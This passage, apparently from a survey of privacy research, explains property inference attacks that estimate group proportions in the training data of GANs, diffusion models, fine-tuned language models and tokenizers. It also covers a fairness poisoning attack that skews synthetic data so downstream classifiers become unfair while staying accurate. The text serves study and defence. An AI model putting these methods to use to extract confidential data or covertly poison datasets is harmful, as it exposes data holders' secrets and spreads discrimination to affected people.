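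The chosen inputs did worse than 20,000 random samples, but it is fairer to compare them with a similar number of random samples. In four of the five tasks, the chosen inputs usually gave a better estimate than random samples when the outsider could draw fewer than about 150. On CelebA, the fifth task, the chosen inputs had an average error of 9.8 points, more than twice the error expected by chance from 100 random, perfectly labelled images. Zhou and colleagues suggest that chosen inputs would suit an outsider who pays for each sample or is afraid of being noticed. However, the method requires training 100 GANs, which is a lot of work to avoid drawing a few hundred more images.

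### Diffusion models and ready-made classifiers

Diffusion models usually copy proportions more faithfully than GANs, which makes counting more accurate. Hu and Pang (2023), in *PriSampler*, a paper that also proposes a defence, tested the attack on tables and faces. For the tables they trained TabDDPM on census records, a bank's customer records and patient records, then estimated the shares of 12 groups by counting the relevant column. The true shares ranged from 6% to 69%. Every estimate was within two points, as these examples show:

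| Dataset | Group | True share | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers | Credit score below 600 | 30.19% | 29.42% |
| Bank customers | Living in Germany | 25.20% | 25.71% |
| Bank customers | Men | 54.47% | 56.16% |
| Patients | Smokers | 8.84% | 7.84% |
| Census | Black people | 9.64% | 8.88% |
| Census | Divorced people | 13.61% | 13.72% |

A lender has reason to keep its share of customers with low credit scores from rivals, because that share partly reflects how risky its business is. The estimates for small groups are less accurate in relative terms. The estimate for smokers was off by one percentage point, which is 11% of the true share.

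The same method can estimate proportions within part of a dataset. Luo and colleagues point out that a group's share of one class may be more sensitive than its overall share. From the lender's 1,000-row table, an outsider could estimate the approval rates of men and women separately, with a typical sampling error of two or three percentage points for each. Those rates could embarrass the lender more than the 70/30 split.

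For images, Hu and Pang trained 20 diffusion models of four types on sets of CelebA photographs in which 10% to 50% of the images showed men. The errors in the estimated share of men ranged from 0 to 6.8 percentage points and depended heavily on the type of model. One type had an average error of about one point. Another averaged nearly four, and when 10% of its training images showed men, the estimate was 6.4%. Most of the larger errors were underestimates in datasets where men were the minority. Bias amplification would be expected to cause such underestimates, but so would a classifier that mistook men for women too often.

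Hu and Pang found that estimates stabilized after about 500 samples, for both tables and images. At that sample size, chance adds less than two percentage points of error on average, so other errors begin to outweigh it. They also took ten snapshots of one diffusion model during training and found that the estimates generally became more accurate as the images improved. Developers should therefore expect a model that imitates its training data better to reveal the data's proportions more accurately.

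An outsider also needs a classifier but may not have to train one, as Luo and colleagues showed using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To label a face, the outsider gives CLIP a description of each group and picks the group whose description best fits the image. On the AFAD age groups, CLIP was 91% accurate, compared with 80% for a classifier the researchers had trained on labelled AFAD faces. They warn that CLIP can fail on specialised material such as medical images, for which the outsider would still need labelled examples.

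A more accurate classifier did not always produce better estimates. Luo and colleagues drew 200 images from each of three diffusion models trained on equal numbers of images from each AFAD age group. Their own classifier gave errors of 5.5, 8.3 and 10.2 points, and CLIP gave 10.7, 4.0 and 8.7. When the groups are of equal size, the estimate depends on whether the classifier's mistakes in each direction balance out, and a more accurate classifier's mistakes can be less balanced. Across true shares from 10% to 90%, the errors were typically below ten points. Luo and colleagues compared them with the errors of an attacker who picks a number between 0 and 1 at random. This is a weak baseline, since such an attacker would miss a true share of 50% by 25 points on average.

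### From research models to public ones

Most of these experiments had favourable conditions. The images were 32 or 64 pixels on each side, and the training sets had between 1,000 and 50,000 images. The researchers usually trained the property classifier on different photographs from the same collection as the target model's training data. In their main experiments on GANs, Zhou and colleagues used only true shares from 30% to 70%, where an error of a given number of percentage points matters less than it would for a small group. If a group's true share was 5%, a classifier that was 95% accurate for both members and non-members would label 9.5% of the images as belonging to that group.

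Hu and Pang attacked two publicly available face generators that other researchers had trained on 70,000 photographs. They estimated the shares of men, young people, smiling people and people with glasses from 50,000 generated images at a time, with errors of 0.2 to 4.0 percentage points across the four attributes. Nobody had labelled the training photographs, so Hu and Pang used their own classifier to estimate the "true" shares too. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of classifier error, which affects both numbers in much the same way. Sampling error is also almost zero with so many images, so the reported errors mostly reflect the gap between the models' output and their training data. That gap is small, which favours an attacker.

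These face generators produce random faces without a prompt, so their output has a single long-run share, r*. For a text-to-image model, r* depends on the prompt. Kolors produced far fewer women for requests in Chinese than in English. An outsider can measure either share precisely by generating enough images, but can't use it to estimate the share of women in the training data without knowing how the prompt and the model's settings affect the output. There is also usually no public count to check the estimate against.

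### Groups too rare to count

Counting fails for very small groups because false matches can far outnumber real ones. Suppose one person's photographs make up 0.05% of a training set, and an outsider draws 10,000 images from a model that copies this share. About five of the images should show the person. But if the classifier wrongly recognises the person in 1% of the other images, it will also produce about 100 false matches.

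*Property Existence Inference against Generative Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the easier question of whether the training data contained any examples of such a group. In Suri and Evans's game, the group's share would be zero in one candidate distribution and above zero in the other. The group might be photographs of one person, pictures of one model of car, or paintings by one artist. A car manufacturer could use such a test to find out whether someone had trained a generative model on its pictures without permission.

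The method measures resemblance instead of counting. The outsider collects a few images of the group, for example three photographs of the person, which need not come from the training data. A neural network converts these and the generated images into lists of numbers that are close together for images of the same person or car. For each collected image, the outsider adds up its similarity to the generated images that resemble it most, adjusting for images in either set that resemble almost everything. A high total suggests that the group was in the training data, and the outsider uses shadow models to set the threshold.

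Wang and colleagues measured success by the AUC, the probability that a group that was in the training data gets a higher score than one that was not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. They tested six generative models on each of three datasets:

| Kind of group | AUC, resemblance | AUC, counting labels |
|---|---|---|
| Models of car | 0.95–0.97 | 0.66–0.87 |
| Classes of object or animal | 0.81–0.98 | 0.67–0.82 |
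| Individual people | 0.62–0.64 | 0.53–0.59 |

The test works very well for cars but poorly for people, where privacy matters most. When Wang and colleagues set the threshold to wrongly flag only 1% of absent people, the test detected 2% to 4% of those who were present. They suggest that faces are harder because people look more alike than cars do, and because they had fewer photographs of each person. With more photographs, the AUC for people rose above 0.74. Increasing the training set from 5,000 to 30,000 faces gave little protection. The AUC for diffusion models fell from 0.69 to 0.64, and the results for other types of model barely changed.

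Wang and colleagues also tried the idea on Stable Diffusion, which its developers trained on billions of captioned images. They cut a large square out of a painting, asked the model to fill it in and measured how closely the result resembled the original. They expected the model to do better with the styles of artists it had seen, and this measure distinguished those styles from absent ones with an AUC of 0.75. However, the test may have partly separated real paintings from altered photographs, or well-known artists from everything else. Wang and colleagues couldn't be sure that any real artist was missing from the training data, so for the absent styles they used photographs that software had made to look like oil paintings. For the present styles, they chose 100 artists whose work Stable Diffusion could already imitate closely when given their names. The test also looked only for the presence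 of a style and did not estimate anyone's share of the data.

### Using a group share against an individual

An estimated proportion can also help with membership inference, an attack aimed at one person's record. In a common version for GANs, the attacker looks for the generated image that most resembles the person's photograph. If the match is much closer than a reference GAN can produce, the attacker concludes that the photograph was in the training set.

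Zhou and colleagues modified this attack to accept a looser match for people in the majority group and require a closer one for people in the minority. The adjustment to the threshold is proportional to 2P − 1, where P is the share of the training data from the person's group. In a dataset that is 30% male, 2P − 1 is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 for a woman and −0.4 for a man. They tested the attack on GANs trained on 2,048 CelebA photographs. With 30% men in the training data, the adjustment raised the AUC from 0.52, barely better than guessing, to 0.61. The adjustment still helped when the attacker assumed the wrong share of men, as long as the assumed share was clearly below 50%. The benefit disappeared as the assumed share approached 50%.

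The improvement probably has little to do with recognising individual photographs. If half of the people outside the training set were men, an attacker who ignored the GAN and guessed that every woman was in the set and every man was not would achieve an AUC of 0.60. An attacker who knows the group share can infer which kind of person is more likely to be in the data, but this helps only if the people being considered have a different mix from the training set. For the lender's 10,000 applications, an outsider choosing between a man and a woman from a town with equal numbers of each should guess the man, at odds of 7 to 3. If the outsider already knows that 70% of the possible applicants are men, they learn nothing more about either person from the split.

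## Estimating proportions from fine-tuned language models

An outsider can find the share of men in the lender's synthetic table by counting the entries in the gender column. Suppose the lender instead fine-tunes a language model on 10,000 letters from applicants, each paired with its reply. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already been trained on a large body of general text (pre-training) and trains it further on a smaller, specialised set. Few of the letters state the applicant's gender directly. Some mention a wife or a pregnancy, and many give no clue.

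If the model's letters are like the real ones, an outsider who discards the unclear ones can get the share of men wrong even if every remaining label is right. For example, suppose 70% of the letters are from men, and 40% of the men's letters and 60% of the women's reveal the writer's sex. The clear letters from men then make up 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of the total and those from women 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%, so the share of men among the clear letters is 28/46, or about 61%. The output also depends on the prompt, because a language model continues the text it receives. A prompt that mentions pregnancy will produce mostly letters from women, whatever the training data contained.

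Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested how well an outsider can estimate proportions in spite of this. Their benchmark, PropInfer, uses ChatDoctor, a collection of conversations in which a patient describes a problem and a doctor replies. They had the language model GPT-4o label each patient's gender and kept the 29,791 conversations where the gender was clear. From these they drew training sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female, with three sets at each share. They fine-tuned the open models Llama-1, Pythia and Llama-3, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, on these sets. Dropping the unclear conversations made the true shares exact, but it also made the test easier than estimating proportions from the lender's letters would be.

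### What each kind of fine-tuning learns

Call the patient's message x and the doctor's reply y. The probability of a whole conversation is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

PropInfer has two fine-tuning modes. In chat-completion mode, the model learns to generate both the question x and the answer y, so the loss is −log P(x) − log P(y | x). This mode suits a tool that helps both patients and doctors write. In question-answering mode, the model learns to generate only the answer, so the loss is −log P(y | x). This mode suits a chatbot that answers patients, since they supply the questions.

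Patients usually reveal their gender in x, so in chat-completion mode the term −log P(x) includes the loss L(q) from the lender's derivation, which is lowest when the model's share of women matches the data. Question-answering mode omits −log P(x), so women could make up 30% or 90% of the patients the model generates with the same loss, provided it replied equally well to each patient.

If an outsider gets such a model to write a patient's message anyway, the result depends heavily on pre-training. Before fine-tuning, 64.2% of the patients Llama-1 generated were female, compared with 67.7% for Pythia and 62.6% for Llama-3.

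### Labelling conversations and counting words

The simpler of the two methods in PropInfer adds prompts to the sampling estimator used for images. The outsider sends the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question." and collects 2,000 continuations. GPT-4o labels each patient as female, male or unclear, and the outsider calculates the share of women among the clear cases. Huang and colleagues averaged the results from three openings. The method requires only black-box access and enough knowledge of the data to write a suitable opening.

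The other method uses shadow models and doesn't require the outsider to label the target model's output. Suppose, for example, that doctors use the word "ovaries" in 20% of their replies to women and in none of their replies to men. If the share of replies that go to women is r, the word appears in 0.2 × r of all replies, which is 6% when r is 30% and 14% when r is 70%. An outsider who finds the word in 10% of the replies can infer that r is 50%.

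A real outsider doesn't know the 20% in advance, or which words to look for. Huang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned five or six shadow models at each of seven shares of women, from 20% to 80%. They generated about 100,000 texts per opening from each model and recorded what fraction of the texts contained each word. They kept the words whose frequencies varied most consistently with the share of women and fitted a regression to predict the share from those frequencies. They then applied the regression to the target model's word frequencies.

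This method requires much more access. The outsider must know the pre-trained model, the fine-tuning procedure and the size of the training set. They must also have similar conversations, labelled by gender, that differ from the target's only in the proportion of women. In the experiments, these came from the part of ChatDoctor that the target models were not trained on. A rival lender with its own letters might nearly meet this last requirement, but its applicants would probably differ in other ways too.

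### How accurate the estimates of gender were

The table gives the average error in percentage points for true shares of 30%, 50% and 70%, in that order. Huang and colleagues compared their methods with two baselines. One asks the model directly what percentage of patients were female. The other also trains shadow models, but uses perplexity instead of word frequencies. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts given texts, in this case conversations with women and with men.

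| Model | Method | Question-answering mode | Chat-completion mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | Labelling | 36.5 / 15.5 / 1.5 | 1.7 / 2.6 / 3.3 |
| | Word frequency | 11.4 / 7.3 / 6.9 | 3.4 / 0.0 / 6.6 |
| | Perplexity | 28.7 / 9.4 / 24.2 | 35.2 / 14.5 / 5.3 |
| | Asking outright | 23.2 / 4.0 / 18.6 | 22.8 / 7.7 / 18.6 |
| Pythia | Labelling | 46.8 / 23.5 / 10.3 | 3.6 / 5.6 / 2.2 |
| | Word frequency | 22.0 / 8.0 / 9.3 | 3.3 / 3.3 / 6.7 |
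| | Perplexity | 22.3 / 11.3 / 25.8 | 4.3 / 9.9 / 9.4 |
| Llama-3 | Labelling | 23.6 / 5.8 / 14.0 | 0.6 / 1.3 / 1.3 |
| | Word frequency | 8.3 / 7.3 / 10.7 | 2.5 / 3.3 / 5.8 |
| | Perplexity | 13.3 / 25.0 / 19.0 | 17.8 / 19.9 / 6.2 |
| | Asking outright | 14.3 / 4.9 / 19.9 | 18.0 / 4.0 / 16.2 |

(Pythia gave no answer when asked outright.)

In chat-completion mode, labelling works about as well as it does for the best image models. Llama-3's error was 1.3 points at a true share of 50%, which by Suri and Evans's measure is equivalent to seeing up to roughly 1,400 real conversations. Just 1,000 generated texts were enough to bring the average error below four points for all three models.

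Labelling fails in question-answering mode, where its average error was larger than that of always answering 50%. Always answering 50% would give errors of 20, 0 and 20 points at true shares of 30%, 50% and 70%, or 13.3 on average, while labelling averaged 17.8 for Llama-1, 26.8 for Pythia and 14.5 for Llama-3. Llama-1's error was only 1.5 points at a true share of 70%, but probably because that share happened to be close to the 64.2% women that the model produced before fine-tuning. If its larger errors were overestimates, as seems likely, the method estimated about 66% women whether the true share was 30% or 50%.

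Word frequencies recovered part of the missing information, with average errors of 8.5 points for Llama-1 and 8.8 for Llama-3. For Pythia the average was 13.1, hardly better than always answering 50%. In chat-completion mode, the selected words were mostly direct signs of gender, such as "his", "her" and "female". In question-answering mode, the words for Llama-3 included "cigarette", "quit" and "nifedipine", a blood pressure drug, all of which became rarer as the share of women rose. Perhaps male patients in these conversations received more advice about smoking and blood pressure, and the replies reflected this.

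The errors for word frequency may be lower than they would be for other true shares. The true shares tested, 30%, 50% and 70%, were all among the seven that Huang and colleagues used for the shadow models, and the regression seems to have returned values close to those seven. Two exact answers and one miss of ten points would give the average error of 3.3 points over three models and the reported spread of 4.7. A true share between those values, such as 45%, might have been harder to estimate. The method also depends on knowing the pre-trained model. When the shadow models were built on Llama-3 and the target on Llama-1, the errors in question-answering mode were about 20 points at both 30% and 70%, the same as always answering 50%, though the mismatch made little difference in chat-completion mode.

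The model's settings affect the estimates, as they did for the lender's table. At a temperature of 0.5, labelling the outputs of chat-completion Llama-3 gave an estimate of 20.0% women when the true share was 30%, and 86.9% when it was 70%. The formula for a group chosen in a single step predicts 15.5% and 84.5%, which is surprisingly close given how many words can indicate gender.

The same group repeated the measurements in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about a defence applied after fine-tuning. For Llama-1 without the defence, labelling estimates of the share of women were off by an average of 3.5 points in chat-completion mode and 18.1 in question-answering mode. The average error in chat-completion mode also varied with the opening, from 2.6 to 7.2 points across four new openings, and was highest with "Hi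 doctor, I have a health concern."

Huang and colleagues also tested a rarer property with another model, Qwen-2.5. They trained it on medical calculations, of which 3%, 5% or 7% used a particular formula for kidney function. In chat-completion mode, estimates from labelling were off by 1.0 percentage point on average and those from word frequency by 0.9. Always guessing 5% would have been off by 1.3 points, so the outsider learned very little. In question-answering mode, estimates from labelling were off by 20.8 points. The researchers had to tell the model not to calculate body mass index, which it did by default, and such an instruction can change how often the other formulas appear.

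### Diagnoses, and leakage that comes with the task

The 2025 study also estimated the share of patients with particular medical concerns. The researchers fine-tuned models on 50,000 ChatDoctor conversations, of which 5.10% concerned mental disorders, 12.68% digestive disorders and 10.6% childbirth, including pregnancy and infertility. They did not try word frequencies here, because similar data that differed only in diagnosis would have been hard to find. The table gives average errors in percentage points, for question-answering mode first and chat-completion mode second. The rows marked "before fine-tuning" give the labelling method's errors on the pre-trained model.

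| Model | Method | Mental disorders | Digestive disorders | Childbirth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | Labelling | 2.6 / 1.8 | 3.9 / 1.4 | 8.0 / 7.0 |
| | Asking outright | 7.7 / 8.6 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 9.2 / 9.2 |
| | Before fine-tuning | 3.5 | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia | Labelling | 1.8 / 1.9 | 3.7 / 1.8 | 7.6 / 6.2 |
| | Before fine-tuning | 1.8 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Llama-3 | Labelling | 1.4 / 0.6 | 1.8 / 1.8 | 7.7 / 4.6 |
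| | Asking outright | 20.0 / 5.0 | 14.2 / 12.6 | 10.3 / 10.3 |
| | Before fine-tuning | 3.5 | 4.6 | 10.3 |

The estimates for digestive disorders are fairly good, and in chat-completion mode they are clearly better than those from the pre-trained models. For mental disorders, an error of 1.8 points is more than a third of the true share, and an outsider learned no more from the fine-tuned Pythia than from the pre-trained one. Asking Llama-1 directly gave almost exactly the right share of digestive disorders, but its answers on the other two were so poor that this was probably luck.

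Childbirth was the clear failure, since even the best estimate was off by 4.6 percentage points, over 40% of the true share. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had discouraged the pre-trained models from writing about pregnancy and abortion. This might explain the error for Llama-3, which produced childbirth conversations only 0.28% of the time before fine-tuning, but it is a poor explanation for Llama-1 and Pythia, which were released without safety training and had nearly the same error.

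Diagnoses leaked in both question-answering and chat-completion modes, but gender leaked to the labelling method only in chat-completion mode. According to Huang and colleagues, diagnoses leaked in both modes because the patient and the doctor both discuss them, so question-answering training still covers them.

They also concede that leakage may be unavoidable when a property is correlated with what the model has to learn. A chatbot that suggests diagnoses has to account for digestive disorders being more common than mental disorders among its patients, since the same vague complaint should lead to different answers in different populations. No training method could remove that information without making the chatbot worse. But they argue that owners usually want to hide only a few properties, and that these tend to have little to do with the model's purpose. Their example is a customer-service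 model, which can answer questions without information about whether the company's customers are mostly poor.

This argument works best for question-answering models. The lender's model can reply to a letter without having learned that 70% of applicants are men, as long as the letter contains the information the reply depends on. If the lender wants a model to write realistic letters, for example to test new software, the mix of applicants is part of the task. Even a model that only writes replies will learn something about the split if men and women tend to need different replies and some letters don't make the writer's gender clear. How unrelated a property is to the task is therefore a matter of degree, and has to be judged for each property and use.

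### What a tokenizer reveals without any generated text

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can reveal the proportions of the text used to build it, even to an outsider who never runs the language model. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a body of text, and merges it into a new token. The procedure repeats this tens of thousands of times. The ordered list of merges is often public even when the model is not, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate their costs.

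Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, showed how to work back from this list to the mix of languages. Each merge implies that the chosen pair was at least as common as every other pair at that step. Suppose that a tokenizer was built on English and French, with an English share of α, and that four pairs have these invented counts per thousand:

| Pair | English | French |
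|---|---|---|
| th | 30 | 5 |
| es | 10 | 25 |
| ou | 8 | 20 |
| in | 18 | 8 |

If "th" comes before "es" in the list, then 30α + 5(1 − α) ≥ 10α + 25(1 − α), so α is at least 50%. If "ou" comes before "in", then 8α + 20(1 − α) ≥ 18α + 8(1 − α), so α is at most 54.5%. These two comparisons narrow the English share to a range of less than five percentage points, and a real list provides a vast number of such comparisons. Some of the inequalities will conflict because the outsider counts pairs in sample texts rather than in the original data, so Hayase and colleagues solve for the shares that violate the inequalities least.

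The typical error was around 0.015 percentage points for tokenizers built for the study from ten languages. It rose to about 1.7 points when pairs were counted in Wikipedia articles but the tokenizers had been built on general web pages. Different kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, were also harder to separate because they share most of their vocabulary, and the typical error for them was 1.3 points.

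They then applied the method to commercial tokenizers. They estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, up from 3.2% for GPT-3.5's, and that about 63% of the text for GPT-3.5's was computer code. These estimates describe the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Meta disclosed that 4.5% of the original Llama's training data came from books, but Hayase and colleagues estimated 23.1% for its tokenizer and suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mix. The method also reveals little about fine-tuning data, because a company that fine-tunes an existing model normally keeps its tokenizer, so the lender's letters would not affect the merges.

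Later work has estimated proportions in finer detail. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a token's position in the list to estimate how common it was, since frequent strings tend to merge early. From a token containing a pornographic actress's name, the researchers estimated that web pages related to her made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. OpenAI has not released those data, so they could check the estimate only indirectly, by polluting public datasets to reproduce the appearance of such tokens. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to any token and tested it on SmolLM, whose training data are public. The relative error was about 6% for both single tokens and broad categories of text, compared with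 9% for Hayase and colleagues' method on the categories.

A tokenizer can also help an outsider test whether a particular dataset was used. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, looked for unusual tokens that would enter the vocabulary only if the dataset was included. Their best method reached an AUC of 0.77 on a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens, and tokenizers with larger vocabularies were more vulnerable. None of these studies estimated a demographic group's share of the data, although the share of text in Hindi or Arabic gives some indication of whose writing a developer collected.

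### What this means for large commercial models

The evidence on demographic shares comes from small open models that researchers fine-tuned themselves. Huang and colleagues (2026) describe labelling and word frequency as the only methods shown to work on language models, and they had not tried either on a commercial product. An outsider examining a commercial product would need to know whether its developer had trained it on whole conversations or only on replies, because the error from labelling can differ by 30 points or more between the two. The outsider would also have to get the system, which is designed to answer users, to write a user's message instead.

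Research on estimating the make-up of pre-training data has gone further, but for kinds of text rather than groups of people. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) sampled text from eight open models using neutral prompts, sorted it with a classifier and corrected for the classifier's known mistakes, much as an outsider can correct a count of generated faces. It then compared the estimates with each model's published data mix. For the 65-billion-parameter Llama, using six kinds of text, the estimate overlapped with the published mix by 94%, meaning that moving 6% of the total would make them match. A guess of "all web pages" would have overlapped by 82%, because web pages made up that share of the mix. With 17 kinds of text, the overlap for other models was between 62% and 66%, and with 87 programming languages it was 30%.

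Commercial models are trained further after pre-training, which can change what they write about when the prompt specifies no topic. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave several models almost empty prompts and found that each model family strongly favored certain topics. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time, while Llama's most frequent subject was literature, at 9.1%. Over half of GPT-OSS's training text is unlikely to have been programming and mathematics, but OpenAI has not published the proportions.

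An outsider who has a fine-tuned model's parameters may be able to estimate the proportions in its fine-tuning data without using generated text. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's parameters before and after fine-tuning and measured which kinds of example would have pushed them in the direction they actually moved. On BERT, an older and much smaller language model, the average error in the share of each kind of example was 4.6 points, compared with 15.4 for assuming equal shares. On GPT-2 Small, the method's average error was 10.4 points. The method requires the parameters of both versions and labelled examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data, so it could not be used on a commercial model that outsiders can reach only through prompts.

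## How copied proportions carry bias into classifiers, images and later models

The software company that receives the lender's synthetic table wants to build a classifier that recommends approvals, not to learn the lender's secrets. That classifier may work less well for women because only about 300 of the table's 1,000 rows describe them. It may also recommend refusing women more often because the lender did. Because these problems have different causes, fixing one may not fix the other.

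### Few examples and old decisions

Suppose the company sorts applicants into 20 income bands and estimates an approval rate for each sex in each band. An average band contains 35 men and 15 women. By chance alone, the estimates would typically be off by about 8 percentage points for men and 12 for women, so the classifier would misjudge more women.

The company could ask for a longer table, but this helps only up to a point. The synthesizer learned from 3,000 real applications by women, or 150 per band, and from 350 per band by men. The rates in those records will already differ from the rates among applicants in general by nearly 4 points for women and nearly 3 for men. If the synthesizer copies those rates, even a table of a million rows would contain the same errors.

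A classifier can be less accurate for a minority even when there are plenty of records. Suppose a simple classifier has to apply one rule to everybody. Rule A is right for 90% of men and 60% of women, and rule B is right for 60% of men and 90% of women. In a table that is 70% male, rule A is right 81% of the time and rule B 69%, so training selects rule A. With equal numbers of men and women, the rules would tie at 75%. A more flexible classifier could learn a separate rule for each sex, but it would need enough records of women to learn theirs.

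Copied outcome rates are harder to call an error, because a classifier that matches the lender's approval rates has learned the past decisions correctly, including the 20-point demographic parity gap. Adding more records of women would only bring its approval rate for them closer to 30%. Deleting the sex column may not help much either, because other columns, such as occupation, can indicate an applicant's sex.

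The gap can also grow beyond 20 points, because most classifiers use a cutoff to turn a probability into a yes or a no. A classifier that knew only an applicant's sex, and approved anyone whose estimated chance was at least 40%, would approve every man and no women. A real classifier would rarely be this extreme, because it would also use incomes and debts, which vary among applicants of the same sex, but a cutoff can still widen the gap considerably.

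### Classifiers trained on synthetic records

Researchers can measure how much unfairness a synthesizer adds by training one classifier on real records and another on synthetic ones, then testing both on real records. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) does this with US census data and calculates the loss of predictive performance separately for four groups. If the loss were the same for all four, the synthetic data would be worse than the real data but no less fair by this measure.

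Alattal, Draghi and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models* (2026), using 10,000 heart disease records and 1,879 diabetes records. They generated 150 tables with each of five synthesizers and trained three kinds of classifier to predict heart attacks or diabetes. They compared the results for Asian patients, whom they treated as the protected group, with those for other ethnic groups.

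The classifiers' overall accuracy mostly stayed about as equal between ethnic groups as it had been with real training data, but the kinds of error they made differed more between groups. Alattal and colleagues measured this with equalised odds, which requires a classifier to have the same rates of detected true cases and false alarms in every group. Two groups can have equal accuracy while one has more missed heart attacks and the other more false alarms.

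A classifier trained on synthetic data can be as accurate as one trained on real data but have less balanced errors across ethnic groups. One type of classifier predicted heart attacks with 91.4% accuracy after training on real records and 91.9% after training on records from BayesBoost, a statistical synthesizer. With the synthetic records, its equalised odds ratio for Black patients relative to Asian patients, which should be 1, was 1.50, and the other two types of classifier had ratios of 1.66 and 1.71. For patients in the "other" ethnic category, the ratios were between 0.46 and 0.60. With real training data, the most noticeable departure from 1 was 1.23, for white patients. BayesBoost deliberately generates extra records from under-represented groups and nearly doubled the share of some of them, but this did not guarantee balanced errors.

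Some of the study's more extreme ratios deserve less weight. On the diabetes data, a classifier trained on output from CopulaGAN, a relative of CTGAN, had a ratio of 2.17 for white patients, but its AUC was only 0.505. It had learned almost nothing about who had diabetes, so its errors in each group were close to arbitrary. The diabetes test set also contained only about 376 patients, few of them Asian, and generating 150 synthetic tables adds no real patients to it. The heart disease records were synthetic, so the "real" baseline for that dataset was not actual patient data.

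Some synthesizers left out whole groups. In the example tables that Alattal and colleagues plotted, DECAF, another relative of the GAN, produced nobody in the "other" or "unknown" ethnic categories of the heart disease data. A classifier trained on such a table can only classify patients from the missing groups using patterns learned from everyone else. Noise can also reduce fairness. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on synthetic data with differential privacy may initially be less fair than the baseline, although several corrections restored fairness without much further loss of performance.

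The skew can also enter through a prompt. Instead of training a synthesizer, an organisation can show a general language model a few example rows and ask for more like them. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers planted biased examples in such prompts. The bias appeared in the generated tables and then in classifiers trained on them. The classifiers were especially vulnerable on complex tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. According to the paper, no small set of features predicts the answer well in such tasks, so a classifier readily picks up a planted correlation.

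All these tests measure a classifier's predictions on a test set, but the people who use the classifier may make fairer or less fair decisions than it recommends. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026), a proposal for generating fairer tables, points out this limitation in its own results.

### Skewing the data on purpose

The 20-point gap in the lender's table came from past decisions, but a data holder could also create a gap deliberately. Luo and colleagues (2024) called this a fairness poisoning attack. The data holder chooses which real records to train a diffusion model on, and the resulting skew passes into the recipient's synthetic dataset and then into the recipient's classifier, neither of which the data holder ever sees.

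The attacker wants the classifier to be unfair but accurate, since the recipient would probably discard an inaccurate one. Luo and colleagues express this with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero if A and B are independent. Let S be a person's group, Y the outcome and X everything else in the record. The attacker looks for a selection of records that

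maximises I(S; Y), subject to |I(X, S; Y) − I₀(X, S; Y)| ≤ ξ,

where I₀ is the value in the original data and ξ is a small tolerance. The quantity to maximise ties the outcome more closely to the group. The constraint keeps the records as a whole about as useful for predicting the outcome as they were before.

In the lender's original records, I(S; Y) is about 0.025 bits. If the approval rates were 60% for men and 7% for women, it would be about 0.20 bits, eight times as much. The table would still be 70% male with an overall approval rate of 44%, so a recipient who checked only those totals would not notice the change.

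In one experiment, the downstream classifier judged whether celebrities in photographs were smiling. The researchers selected half of the diffusion model's training photographs to serve the attack and the other half at random. The demographic parity gap between men and women rose by 33 percentage points, while accuracy fell by only 3.74%. This is a relative loss, so a classifier that would otherwise be right 90% of the time would be right about 87% of the time. For comparison, changing the labels on half of the photographs raised the gap by 45 points but cut accuracy by 19.35%, which would take the same classifier from 90% to about 73%.

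The attack worked best on the models that copied proportions most faithfully. The classifier's gap rose by 29 to 33 points with the three diffusion models, but by only 24 and 17 points with two GANs. These experiments are also better evidence of inherited bias than the health records, because when the researchers changed which photographs they used for training, the classifier's gap changed too.

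An ordinary accuracy check misses the attack because it counts errors regardless of whom they favour. Suppose the software company tests its classifier on 1,000 of the lender's real applications, 700 from men and 300 from women, and it gets 10% wrong in each group. If half the errors in each group are wrong approvals and half are wrong refusals, they cancel out, and the classifier approves 50% of men and 30% of women. If instead all 70 errors about men are wrong approvals and all 30 errors about women are wrong refusals, it approves 420 men, or 60%, and 60 women, or 20%. The gap between men and women doubles from 20 to 40 points, but accuracy is still 90%.

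If a classifier has balanced errors and an error rate of e in each group, the gap between groups can grow by 2e without any loss of accuracy. An increase of 33 points would therefore require an error rate of about one in six. Less accurate classifiers allow more of this kind of manipulation, and the recipient would struggle to notice even a small drop in accuracy without a classifier trained on unskewed data for comparison.

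Measuring the parity gap on real test data would reveal the problem, and so would counting each combination of group and outcome in the synthetic data. Luo and colleagues suggest that recipients use property inference for such an audit. But an audit that finds a large gap between men and women can't establish whether someone deliberately poisoned the dataset or whether it accurately reproduces a lender's decisions.

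### What skewed images do to viewers

Generated images can spread a skew without any classifier, because a person who sees nine men in ten pictures of engineers may take that as evidence of how many engineers are men. In experiments, skewed images have changed people's estimates of such proportions immediately afterwards, but the evidence that they change deeper associations is weak.

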